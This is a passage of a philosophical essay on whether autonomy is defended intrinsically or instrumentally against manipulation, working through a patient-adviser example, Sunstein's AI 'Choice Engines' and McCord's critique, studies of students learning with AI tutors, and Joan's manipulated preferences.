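# Intrinsic and instrumental defences of autonomy against manipulation

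## What autonomy and manipulation are, and what would count as protection

In moral and political philosophy, autonomy means governing one's life by one's own reasons and values. Manipulation is influence through trickery, pressure, or getting around a person's reasoning, and it is distinct from both coercion and rational persuasion. Most people think manipulation is wrong, at least as a rule, and a common explanation is that it violates autonomy. People who give this explanation may mean different things by it. They may think that manipulation tends to leave people worse off, that running one's own life is good in itself, whatever the results, or that each of us has a claim on others to reason with us rather than manipulate us.

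All of these complaints apply to a swindler, so nobody has to choose between them. But some can apply without the others when the influencer (the one trying to change a choice) is skilled, knows more than the decision-maker (the one whose choice it is) and perhaps wishes her well. In those cases, it matters a good deal which complaint one has in mind. Philosophers call manipulation beneficent when the influencer means to help the decision-maker and may well succeed.

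### Autonomy as capacity, condition and right

The Greeks applied the word "autonomy" to self-governing cities. It became a common description of persons only in the Enlightenment, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, and has gained several meanings since. Joel Feinberg counted four, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) lists as the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights. The ideal matters least for manipulation because few people, if any, ever reach it, so protecting only those who do would protect hardly anyone.

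A person meets the threshold for the capacity for autonomy if she can consider her options and answer for her choices. A usable definition must grant this capacity to most adults, because legal responsibility, equal political standing, and the presumption against paternalism (interference with a person against her will for her own good) all depend on it.

Autonomy as a condition is an achievement and comes in degrees. Someone can govern her life in general but fail at one part of it, like a smoker who wants to stop and can't. Philosophers usually require a self-governing person to be competent (able to reason and to control herself, for instance) and to act on authentic desires, meaning desires that are really hers. The best-known test of authenticity, from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, is roughly that a desire is mine if, on reflection, I want to have it. The smoker's craving fails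 this test because, on reflection, she doesn't want to have it.

But reflection has causes too. If someone has spent years trying to influence a person, her considered approval of a desire may be as much a result of that influence as the desire itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of origins. John Christman and Alfred Mele have tried to solve it by adding requirements about the history of a person's desires and reflection, but whether these requirements succeed is still an open question.

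Autonomy as a right is an entitlement to make decisions about one's own life without interference. On a common view, people have this right because of their dignity or their potential for self-government, so someone who makes bad decisions has it as fully as anyone else.

A woman who turns down a job because a friend lied to her about the firm still has her full capacity to choose. Her condition is worse, at least for this decision, because a falsehood steered it. Whether the friend violated her right is a separate question, and the answer can be yes even if the lie kept her out of a job that would have taken over her life.

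### What Irving does to Tonya

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with an example. Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. He has given her his reasons without success, and he won't resort to force. He could still charm her, exaggerate the advantages of X, make her feel guilty about preferring Y, or nag her. He could tell her that her friends will scorn her, or make it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship. He could play on one of her fears about Y until she changes her mind. He could also make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, which people now call gaslighting. Not everyone will agree that all these tactics are manipulation, and although tactics of this kind are easy to recognise, it has proved hard to say what they have in common.

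Cohen (2025) observes in *An Elusive Concept* that the most popular answer is that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason. Taken literally, bypassing fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it to work, but it doesn't fit anything Irving does, because Tonya keeps deliberating throughout. If bypassing means any influence other than argument, it covers far too much, including Cohen's counterexamples of smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum have defended an intermediate version, on which manipulation is hidden influence. This covers misdirection and many psychological tricks, but not nagging, because everyone notices it.

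A second family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, describes the manipulator as moving three psychological "levers", belief, desire and emotion, away from their ideal settings. The result may be a false belief, a desire at odds with what the person thinks she has reason to do, or anger that the facts don't warrant. Iago does this to Othello, often without telling an outright lie. On Noggle's account, the influencer's own opinion determines which settings are ideal, just as a speaker's own beliefs determine whether he is lying. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail is therefore manipulating his listener if he aims to produce more pity than he himself thinks fitting, but not if he thinks their suffering deserves that much weight.

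Defining manipulation as trickery leaves out peer pressure and emotional blackmail, where the target may believe nothing false. Other writers therefore count pressure short of coercion as manipulation too. In their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the physician. The patient is unconvinced about the drug and could refuse it, but takes it to stay on good terms. Few defenders of this view think all manipulation works through pressure.

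Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain why we have one word for both. Noggle (2026), in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*, restates a theory from a book of the previous year that tries to explain this by saying that manipulation induces mistakes. The tricked person adopts a faulty belief or emotion, while the pressured person acts against her own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. The theory is weakest on pressure, because a patient who takes a drug to keep her physician friendly may have sensibly judged that the friendliness was worth it.

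Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* focuses on the influencer's lack of care about whether his method reveals reasons to the other person. An influencer avoids manipulation only if his method reveals such reasons and he would have chosen a different method if it had not. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level because people then eat more of it fails this standard. So does a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment purely because such arguments win votes. Neither needs to wish anyone harm or want anyone to make a mistake.

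Cohen suspects that no definition of manipulation will work. Cohen's *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) argues that ordinary dealings mix argument with other influences too thoroughly for the contrast between them to identify manipulation. Cohen instead treats manipulation as a cluster concept held together by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out at length. The metaphor is more apt when an influence exploits a weakness, lacks transparency or produces unwelcome effects, but no fixed set of such features is required and the concept has no sharp boundary. The question is far from settled, and De Marco and Davies's *Manipulation* introduces a debate between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with one issue scheduled for September 2026 and a second, of commentaries by other philosophers, for March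 2027. Some writers carry on without a settled definition. Cass Sunstein, for example, proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is good enough for that purpose, although anyone checking for manipulation without an agreed definition starts at a disadvantage.

The discussion so far concerns ordinary manipulation, but writers on free will also use the word for reprogramming most or all of a person's mind. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr discuss Alfred Mele's example of Sally, a sweet-natured woman whose values someone replaces overnight. She wakes up, deliberates, and kills her neighbour, and many people have the intuition that she isn't responsible for it. After Irving has nagged Tonya into X, she still has her own values and can resent what he did by their light. Sally no longer has the values that would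 let her do the same. Philosophers have done little so far to work out whether ordinary manipulation does the same thing as reprogramming on a smaller scale.

### A means, a good, or a claim

A thing has instrumental value if it is worth having because of what it leads to, as a vaccination is, and intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, as many people think friendship is. An instrumental reason to protect autonomy is that self-government leads to something else of value, usually welfare. An intrinsic reason is that self-government matters whether or not it leads to anything else of value.

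The second kind includes two different positions. One is that autonomy is a good to promote, which means bringing about as much of it as possible. The other is that autonomy is a claim to respect, which means honouring it in one's own conduct even when a breach would produce more of it.

Another version of Irving and Tonya, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the difference. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner. Now she is tempted to go back, and Irving could use a manipulative tactic to stop her. Anyone who values autonomy as a means to welfare will probably tell him to go ahead, since she will be better off. Anyone who wants to promote autonomy will probably agree, because she will have more control over her life away from the abuser. They may regret that the tactic reduces her autonomy now, but will probably judge that the gain outweighs the loss.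 Only someone who thinks Tonya has a claim to respect will say that the gain doesn't settle whether Irving should manipulate her. So knowing that someone values autonomy for its own sake doesn't tell us whether they would manipulate Tonya.

John Stuart Mill's defence of autonomy can be classed as both intrinsic and instrumental. He called individuality "one of the elements of well-being", which philosophers read as making self-government good in itself. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also traces to Mill the "benefit view", on which we should respect people's choices because a policy of doing so has good results. The two ideas are compatible, because if autonomy is part of well-being, it can be counted among those results. On the rival "authority view", which goes back to Kant, people are entitled to decide for themselves even when interference would serve them better. The encyclopedia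 describes this view as dominant.

An entitlement like that acts as a constraint: a limit on what one may do to a person that doesn't lift merely because crossing it would have better results. Constraints need not be absolute. Suppose Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving is the interrogator who has to find it. Hardly anyone would forbid him to manipulate her. One can accept this and still hold that manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong as far as it goes, though other considerations may outweigh it. The practical difference is that Irving ought to use an honest method if he has one that works. (Sarah Buss denies that manipulation usually takes away autonomy in the first place, since the victim still makes her own choice, and a defender of the claim view has to answer her.)

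### The patient and the adviser

Suppose a patient with a serious illness has to choose between two treatments. An operation gives her the better chance of a long life, but the recovery is hard and there is some risk of dying in surgery. Drugs are gentler and let her stay at home, but they hold the illness back less well. She cares about both how long she lives and how she spends the time, and she hasn't decided how to weigh them. Her adviser believes she should have the operation. He knows much more medicine than she does and can predict fairly well how she will react to what he tells her.

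He can inform her by giving the figures for survival and death together, describing the recovery frankly, asking what she is most afraid of losing, and accepting her answer. Medical ethics requires something like this, called informed consent, and a common condition is that nobody has obtained the consent by manipulation.

He can also manipulate her, even without lying. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, so he could mention only the survival figure. He could bring up a relative who died of the same illness, or let her see that he will be disappointed in her. The adviser has to put one figure first, so some push is unavoidable, as is sometimes pointed out by defenders of nudges, the gentle steering towards better choices that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made famous. But this does little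 to excuse him if he uses the push to steer her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of a man on a crowded subway who can't avoid bumping into people, and who takes the opportunity to bump a job rival out of the door just as it closes.

Accounts of manipulation disagree about this adviser, particularly if he is sincere. Suppose he talks about the relative because he thinks the patient is less frightened than she ought to be. By Noggle's 1996 standard he is offering a sort of counsel, since he is trying to move her emotions towards what he thinks they should be. By Klenk's standard he is manipulating her if he chose the story because it works and would have told it whether or not it helped her see her reasons. A well-meaning influencer will naturally prefer Noggle's standard, but the patient has more reason to prefer Klenk's, because it doesn't let his confidence in his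 own judgment determine whether he manipulated her.

The adviser, the patient and the lawmaker also need different things from a defence of the patient's autonomy. The adviser needs a reason to hold back, and he can usually apply it by examining his own motives. This doesn't always work, because motives can be unconscious. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives neglectful relatives extravagant gifts to make them feel guilty, without consciously meaning to. The patient needs to know whom to trust. She can't inspect anyone's motives, so a principle that binds only sincere people helps her only if she can tell that her adviser is sincere. A lawmaker, or the designer of a system that many people will use, needs a general rule and has to accept that it will sometimes give the wrong result. It is hard to base such a rule on intention. An algorithm that tests versions of a web page and keeps whichever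 holds people's attention may end up using tactics that we would call manipulative in a human being, though nobody chose them. One option is to fault the designer for not taking enough care to prevent this.

### Four tests for a safeguard

A ground is a firm safeguard if the objection it supports still applies in the circumstances where a skilled influencer would most want it not to. The objection can sometimes be outweighed, as the bomb case shows, but it must not stop applying as soon as one of the following is true of the patient and her adviser.

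Does the protection against manipulation hold when manipulation would benefit the person? Suppose the adviser is right and the patient will live longer and more happily after the operation. If harm to her were the only thing wrong with manipulating her, he would be doing nothing wrong, not even pro tanto. Few if any philosophers defend that conclusion outright, but it follows from an instrumental defence applied case by case that counts only her welfare.

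A defence of autonomy that depends on a person being the best judge of her own life is only as strong as that assumption. Paternalism is usually criticised for treating a person as unable to decide what is good for her, but sometimes the influencer really is the better judge, and writers such as Sarah Conly have stressed how systematically human reasoning goes wrong. The adviser knows more than she does about surgery, but he can share that knowledge simply by telling her. He is less likely to know how much a year at home is worth to her, though a sufficiently perceptive adviser might come to predict even that better than she can.

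A ground for protecting autonomy should also be tested against cases where the person later approves of what was done to her. Suppose the patient recovers and says she is glad the adviser pushed her. Her approval may not amount to late consent, because the problem of origins applies to gratitude as much as to desire: the adviser who shaped her choice may also have shaped the outlook from which she now judges it. But her approval can also be genuine. The ground passes the test if it lets us distinguish genuine approval from approval the adviser produced, or if it makes the verdict independent of what she later thinks. If approval is enough by itself, an adviser who can produce it can excuse himself.

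Another test is whether a ground holds when nobody can verify what happened. Noggle gives the example of Smith, who gets Jones very angry about something. To know whether Smith manipulated Jones, an observer would have to know how angry Smith thought Jones already was and should be, and what effect Smith expected to have. Noggle concludes that blame and punishment are poor tools against manipulation and that people had better examine their own intentions. The patient is in the observer's position. She hears only that 90% of patients survive, which is true and which an honest adviser might also have said first. A ground can therefore pass this test for the adviser, who can hold back without a witness, but fail it for the patient, who cannot tell whether the adviser did.

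## Defending autonomy by its results

One reason to leave people's choices alone is that they usually know what is good for them better than anyone else does. John Stuart Mill gives the classic statement of this argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that each person cares more about his own well-being than others do, and that even ordinary people know far more about their own lives than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions about people, which may be false or, even if generally true, may not fit the person in question.

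Mill argued that, as a rule, society may not coerce people for their own good. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, applies this argument to manipulation, which he defines as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He grants that people's most strongly felt objections to manipulation are about respect, but he also asks how a welfarist, who judges actions only by how well people's lives go, could object to it. His answer draws on Mill and on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of particular circumstances is scattered among the people living in them. If choosers know their own interests best, a manipulated choice will probably serve them worse than a free one, and may serve the manipulator instead.

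For a welfarist, the norm against manipulation is a rule of thumb that generally works well. Sunstein acknowledges that following it can lead to serious errors when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the chooser. For example, a smoker who desperately wants to quit may gain a great deal from being manipulated.

### When the adviser is right more often

Under Mill's argument from knowledge, an influencer should leave a choice alone if the chooser is more likely to be right. Suppose the patient deciding between an operation and drugs has a 70% chance of picking the better treatment, judged by the values she holds before her adviser says anything. Her prior values are the standard because steering that changed her values would also change the measure. If the right choice is worth 10 units of welfare to her and the wrong one nothing, leaving her alone is worth 7 units on average.

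Suppose the adviser can always get her to choose what he thinks best. If he is right 60% of the time, steering her is worth 6 units, one less than leaving her alone, so he has no case for it. If he is right 90% of the time, steering her is worth 9 units, a gain of 2. In general, the gain is 10 × (q − p), where q is his chance of being right and p is hers.

Steering makes a difference only when she and the adviser disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the 90% adviser steers her away from a wrong choice in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3) and away from a right one in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). The net improvement in 20% of cases, at 10 units each, gives the average gain of 2. A welfarist accepts that he will sometimes harm her, just as one accepts that a good surgeon loses some patients.

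The argument against steering by the 60% adviser therefore supports steering by the 90% adviser. Because likely harm was the only objection, the 90% adviser's steering is not even pro tanto wrong.

A welfarist can point out that the adviser could tell her what he knows instead of manipulating her. If an honest explanation raises her chance of being right from 70% to 88%, manipulation gains only 0.2 units over honesty, and almost any harm it does will outweigh that. This reply works well when she is less likely to be right than he is because she lacks information he has. It works less well if she is too frightened to take in the figures, or if she handles probabilities badly, as most people do.

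A welfarist might also count the insult as a harm. Sunstein, in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to his critics, says we might see dignity as part of welfare or as an independent value. If it is part of welfare, and the insult of being manipulated lowers the patient's welfare by 3 units, the 90% adviser should hold back, since he would otherwise gain her only 2. But if the right treatment were worth 100 units, he would gain her 20, and the loss of 3 would hardly matter. So she loses this protection when the stakes are highest. If dignity is instead an independent value, anyone who appeals to it is no longer defending autonomy by its results.

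### Sunstein's Choice Engines

The 90% adviser could be an AI system. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, discusses Choice Engines, AI systems that the law would authorise or require to help people with their decisions. An Engine would make up for missing information and for biases that lead people to make their future selves worse off. It would tailor its help to each person, who could always choose something else. Sunstein thinks such systems could greatly increase welfare while preserving autonomy and respecting dignity.

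Sunstein warns that ignorant or self-interested people might take control of Choice Engines, or that the Engines might deceive and manipulate, and he wants legal safeguards against both. In 2015 he had already written that governments shouldn't adopt manipulative nudges. But the defence of free choice that he takes from Mill and Hayek rests on what the chooser knows, and it is hard to see how it could rule out manipulation by a system that knows more. Sunstein also insists on free choice because different consumers care about different things. That is a good reason not to impose one rule on everybody, but it has less force against a system that has learned what each of them cares about.

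Brendan McCord replied to Sunstein's paper in *Brave New Nudge*, an essay for the Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists building AI. McCord thinks the greatest danger of a Choice Engine is that it works. Sunstein remarks that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and McCord complains that Sunstein then pays attention only to the words. A woman who accepts an Engine's recommendation may end up with a better car than she would have picked, but she gets no practice at weighing the options because the Engine does it for her. Doing this once is harmless. McCord argues that after ten years of it, she can still refuse any recommendation but no longer has the judgment that would make refusing worthwhile. As her judgment gets worse, it also makes more sense for her to defer to the Engine, which weakens her judgment further.

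McCord distinguishes agency, which is getting what one wants, from autonomy, which is setting the standards by which one decides what to want. A Choice Engine could give people more agency and less autonomy, and Sunstein would count this as a success because he measures only welfare and the number of options left open. Some of McCord's argument sounds like a claim that self-government matters for its own sake, but much of the essay is about what happens to people who stop choosing, and that part comes from a second argument of Mill's.

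### Choosing as practice

Mill held that we exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when we make a choice. A person who does something because it is the custom makes no choice, and so gets no practice in recognising what is best or in wanting it. Like muscles, these powers are "improved only by being used".

On this argument, the patient should choose even though she may be a worse judge than her adviser, because choosing is how she will improve. So it can justify protecting her from the 90% adviser when the argument from knowledge can't. But it is still an instrumental argument, because choosing is valued for the judgment it produces.

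The value of practice can therefore go into the same sum. Steering gains the patient 2 units today. Suppose that choosing for herself would raise her chance of being right from 70% to 75% in each of her next five decisions of the same importance. The practice is then worth 2.5 units (five times 0.5), so the adviser should let her choose. This holds only if she will make those five decisions without him. If he will steer her through them with a 90% chance of being right, her extra skill will make no difference and the practice is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if this is her last big decision, as it may be for someone seriously ill.

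The argument also does not single out manipulation. A patient who accepts an honest expert's recommendations without thinking loses just as much practice as one whose adviser tricks her. Some manipulation even gives people practice. A teacher who frightens a lazy pupil into doing the exercises, by exaggerating how hard the exam will be, gets him to use his powers. If training is what matters, that counts in the teacher's favour.

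### Students who lost their chatbot

Whether help weakens people's abilities is an empirical question, and researchers have tested it on students. McCord cites *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes how nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes attended four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, but the researchers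 had given it the correct solutions and common student mistakes and told it to offer hints rather than answers.

During practice, students with only their books scored an average of 0.28 out of 1. GPT Base raised this by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, which everyone took without help, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised with only their books. Students who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as the books-only group.

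GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, so it might have harmed students' learning by teaching them its mistakes. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing exam results on the problems it tended to get wrong with those on the problems it tended to get right, and by reading what the students had typed. They concluded that the problem was mainly that students relied on it instead of working out the answers themselves. The most common message was "What is the answer?" Students with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam, which they hadn't.

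McCord reports the 48% and the 17% but leaves out GPT Tutor, which is important to the argument. If a chatbot that withholds answers does little or no harm, then the damage to learning comes from how a person uses help, not from help itself. Later experiments mostly support this. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension, about half of them with an AI that the researchers then took away. On the last three problems, which everyone did unaided, the people who had used the AI solved 76% and the others solved 89%. The AI group also skipped more problems.

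But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite with ordinary ChatGPT. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI did 7.2 percentage points better on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points better a week later, though the later figure is less certain. Most of the students who used AI had it explain things to them. The few who only had it do the work handed in much better essays than the control group, but a week later the advantage was gone. The students chose how to use AI, so this comparison is only suggestive. However, in four of six other experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, steering learners away from simply taking answers raised their later scores.

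The largest trial supports the same conclusion. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, had teachers design AI tools for their own courses and followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, which is large for an educational experiment. Most of the teachers made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, but the trial couldn't show which features caused the improvement. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish study, also worked on this one.

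Mill seems to have been right that people get better at what they practise. His argument gives an adviser a reason to make the patient think instead of handing her a conclusion, as manipulation usually does. But nobody in these experiments was manipulating the students, and mathematics has right answers that a teacher can mark. McCord and Mill have to assume that a person's judgment about how to live declines in the same way.

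### Where the results lead

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly judges autonomy by its results and concludes that the government may sometimes override it. Sunstein explains in a 2013 review for *The New York Review of Books* that she starts from evidence that people are bad at choosing: they eat and borrow too much and save too little. She thinks Mill failed to distinguish ends from means. People generally know what they want from life, but they often go wrong about how to get it, so the government may, and sometimes must, force them to do what serves their own ends. Conly approves of New York's ban on trans fats and would ban cigarettes altogether. She treats people's frustration at such laws as one drawback among others to be weighed, and she thinks autonomy isn't valuable enough to make up for what we lose by choosing badly. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein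 distinguishes "coercive paternalists", who hold views of this kind, from "libertarian paternalists", who prefer nudges.

Conly sets four conditions for a paternalistic law. It must prevent something that really conflicts with the person's long-term ends as that person sees them. It must also work, have benefits that exceed its costs, and do better than alternatives such as education. Citizens can see and oppose a law. But someone who would ban cigarettes because the benefits outweigh the costs has no obvious reason to rule out hidden influence that passes the same test, unless the secrecy is itself a cost.

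Conly's conditions protect the patient more than the simple sum does. She hasn't decided how much a longer life is worth to her compared with time at home, and Conly gives the adviser no authority over such questions about ends. If she had settled on living as long as possible and was refusing the operation because she had misunderstood the odds, the adviser could claim to be correcting her choice of means. Sunstein doubts that the line between means and ends is clear enough to rely on, since someone who keeps putting off a diet may be failing at a goal or may just care more about good meals. An adviser who badly wants the patient to have the operation will find it easy to blame her hesitation on a misunderstanding of the odds.

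Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring", which he posted online in 2012 as *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, makes the opposite case. The earring advises its wearer on how to be happy, and its advice is always better than what she would have come up with. It first advises her to take it off. If she keeps it on, it advises her on big decisions, then on breakfast, and finally on every movement of her muscles, which she learns to follow without thinking. None of the 274 recorded wearers ever regretted following its advice, and they usually became rich and much loved, with large and happy families. When they died, the priests preparing their bodies found that the thinking parts of their brains had wasted away.

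The earring is a better adviser than the one who is right 90% of the time. It is also always there, so the wearer never needs the judgment she has lost, and Mill's point about practice doesn't apply. Nor does it manipulate her, since it advises her openly and begins with a warning. If only results matter, she should keep it on, but the idea horrifies many readers. One reader said she didn't care who was living such a good life as long as someone was. Alexander responded by asking whether people would swallow a worm that ate their brain, took over their goals and then lived much the same life, only better.

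*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* (2026) is an essay by a man who does not share the usual horror at the earring. He takes stimulants for ADHD and is glad that they help him do what he already wanted to do. He thinks the usual reading treats agency as sacred and mistakes effort and uncertainty for good things, when we only put up with them because we lack perfect advice. He sees no reason to say that the wearer is gone if her goals and affections continue. One commenter replied that if Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. The author answered that this matters to someone who enjoys playing, but that someone who only wants to win should use the computer.

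The disagreement is about whether we value making decisions for its own sake or only as a way of getting other things we want. A consistent instrumentalist can take the second view and put the earring on. The wearers' wasted brains make this harder to accept than it needs to be, as a reader of the original story complained. He suggested imagining glasses instead, which make dishonest people look dishonest and salad taste amazing, with a dial the wearer can turn up as far as she likes. She would feel that she was making all her own decisions. Someone who would refuse the glasses even after hearing that they lead to a better life probably values self-government for more than its results.

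### Bias, trust and power

Unlike the earring, real advisers are often wrong about how often they are right, and an instrumentalist can use this to argue against manipulation. The 90% is the adviser's own estimate, and he may be a surgeon whose income depends on operating. Suppose that some of the advisers who believe they are right 90% of the time really are, while the rest are right only 40% of the time because their interests distort their judgment. Steering by such advisers leaves patients better off on average only if more than 60% of the advisers are reliable. Officials make mistakes too, and Sunstein values freedom of choice partly as a safety valve for when they do. This reasoning can support a general rule against manipulation, even by good advisers. But it provides no objection to a good adviser's manipulation in a single case, and it weakens as advisers get better or as good ones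 become easier to identify.

Manipulation can also destroy trust. Sunstein says its distinguishing mark is often a justified sense of betrayal afterwards. A patient who finds out that her adviser played on her fears may stop listening to doctors, including honest ones, and may tell her friends. If there is a 20% chance that she finds out, the loss of trust has to do more than 10 units of harm to outweigh the 2 units of benefit he brings her, which is possible if she then avoids treatment for years. But a skilled manipulator can make discovery very unlikely, and a grateful patient may go on trusting him even after she knows. So the threat of lost trust restrains clumsy manipulators most. The threat is more effective against a whole profession, because a practice that thousands of doctors follow is hard to keep secret.

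A system that steers millions of people also gives whoever controls it the power to steer them all somewhere else, and McCord points out that a manipulative Choice Engine would exploit the habit of deferring to a good one. He also expects people who already deliberate well to use such systems as tools and others to hand over their judgment, leaving the capacity for self-rule with those who already had it. Mistakes also become harder to find when everyone follows the same adviser, because there may be nobody left whose experience would show that the advice was wrong. When patients choose for themselves, some try the treatment that experts advise against, and everyone can learn from how they do. McCord reads Hayek as making this point about knowledge in general, that people produce it by acting on their own judgment and living with the consequences.

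The danger from concentrated power has little bearing on one doctor advising one patient, because that adds almost nothing to anybody's power. But unlike bias, this danger doesn't shrink as the adviser improves. The more often a system is right, the more people will defer to it, and the more influence its owner could have over them.

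## When manipulation changes how results are judged

An adviser who is right 90% of the time, judged by the values his patient held before he spoke to her, could raise his success rate by changing those values. If he recommends an operation that would prolong her life and gets her to care only about living longer, the operation becomes the right choice by her new values, even though his medical knowledge has not improved.

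Manipulation can change how a result is judged whenever we call the result good because the person prefers or approves of it. An influencer can then produce a "good" result either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want what he gives them. In the second case, the defence of his manipulation is circular: the manipulation is acceptable because its result is good, and the result is good because the manipulation made people like it.

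### Joan's evenings

Suppose Joan values an evening of writing at 10 and an evening of gaming at 4, so she writes. A games company studies what keeps her playing. It sends her flattering messages, times its rewards to her low moods and hints that her stories are no good. A year later she values writing at 2 and gaming at 12, and she plays every evening.

Joan's evenings used to be worth 10 to her and are now worth 12, but the first number is measured by her old values and the second by her new ones, so the increase doesn't show that the company has done her a small favour. To compare writing with gaming we need a single standard, and there are at least four candidates. I made up the numbers in the last two rows, since they can't be derived from Joan's preferences.

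| Judged by | Writing | Gaming | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier preferences | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Her later preferences | 2 | 12 | +10 |
| What she would want on full reflection | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| A fixed account of welfare | 5 | 7 | +2 |

Judged by her earlier preferences, Joan is 6 worse off each evening, and the company can't make that result look better by changing her tastes. But this standard still permits manipulation that serves the tastes she already has. If Joan still valued writing at 10 but was tempted to play after a bad week, a friend could make her 6 better off by lying to get her back to writing. The standard also counts as harmful some changes that most of us would welcome. Suppose a boy values gaming at 10 and writing at 4, and after a year with a good teacher he values gaming at 2 and writing at 12. By his earlier preferences, the teacher has made him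 6 worse off each evening, just as the company did to Joan. It is also unclear how far back to look for the earlier preferences. If the company had been working on Joan since she was nine, her preferences at thirty would already be partly its product.

Judged by her later preferences, the company has made Joan better off by 10. This standard permits any change of taste that works. If better psychologists helped the company raise the value of gaming to 50, it would count as having done her even more good. The standard is partly reasonable, because people often grow into a job or a marriage and learn things about it that they couldn't have known before. But Joan may also have lost the ability to see what was good about writing.

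One way to avoid both problems is to ask what Joan would want if she knew all the relevant facts and thought them through calmly. If she would then value writing at 8 and gaming at 5, the company has harmed her, however much she enjoys the games. The boy's teacher may well pass this test. But Joan's answer may depend on which values she starts from. She may end up preferring writing if she starts from her old values and gaming if she starts from her new ones, even if she thinks just as carefully about the same facts. If we insist that she start from her old values, we have to say how old. We could instead hope that every starting point leads to the same conclusion, but nobody has shown that it does. Nobody can observe this ideal reflection, so an influencer can always claim that he is leading her to values she would have reached anyway. Even if he is right, the standard doesn't rule out tricking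 her into them.

A fixed account of welfare lists what makes a life go well, such as health, knowledge, friendship and achievement, whatever the person thinks of it. The company can't change the list by changing Joan, but somebody has to choose the items and decide how much each counts. The result in the table depends on the assumptions that friendship counts for more than achievement, and that Joan plays with friends but writes alone. If the weights were reversed, the company would have harmed her. Under a fixed account, it is also permissible to manipulate people whose preferences conflict with the list, unless self-government is on it. And if pleasure is the only item, the company can change what Joan takes pleasure in without changing the list.

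### The prisoner and the doorkeeper

Political philosophers have met the same problem in arguments about freedom. Thomas Hobbes thought that a man is free if nothing stops him from doing what he wants to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell. Berlin instead counted all the options open to a person, including those he does not want to take.

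Philip Pettit argues in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) that Berlin should have gone further. Suppose a doorkeeper can shut any of the doors whenever he likes, and a woman flatters him so that he may leave them all open. If he does, Berlin has to say that her flattery has made her free, since he takes freedom to be the absence of interference. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as saying that the prisoner freed himself by adapting. Both have found a way to live with someone else's power without reducing it. Pettit concludes that a free person needs doors that nobody can shut at will, and he calls this freedom as non-domination.

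A defender of Berlin can reply that the prisoner has changed only himself, while the flatterer has made the doors more likely to stay open. That is true, but they stay open only while the doorkeeper is pleased with her.

Measuring freedom by the options open to a person stops a jailer from claiming credit for a contented prisoner, but it does little for Joan, because the company hasn't taken any options away. She still has a desk and free evenings, and could write tonight if she wanted to. Pettit's view serves her better because he counts manipulation as interference. A company that can reshape her desires whenever that is profitable has power over her even in the months when it leaves her alone. But to apply his view, we have to be able to tell manipulation from the ordinary ways people change each other's minds.

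### Whose desire is it?

If Joan's desire for gaming isn't really her own, we have a reason not to judge the company by it. Frankfurt's test doesn't give us that reason, because Joan passes it. She wants to play, and when she reflects on this she is glad to be someone who plays. She now thinks of her years of writing as lonely and a little vain. The company has changed both her desire and her opinion of it.

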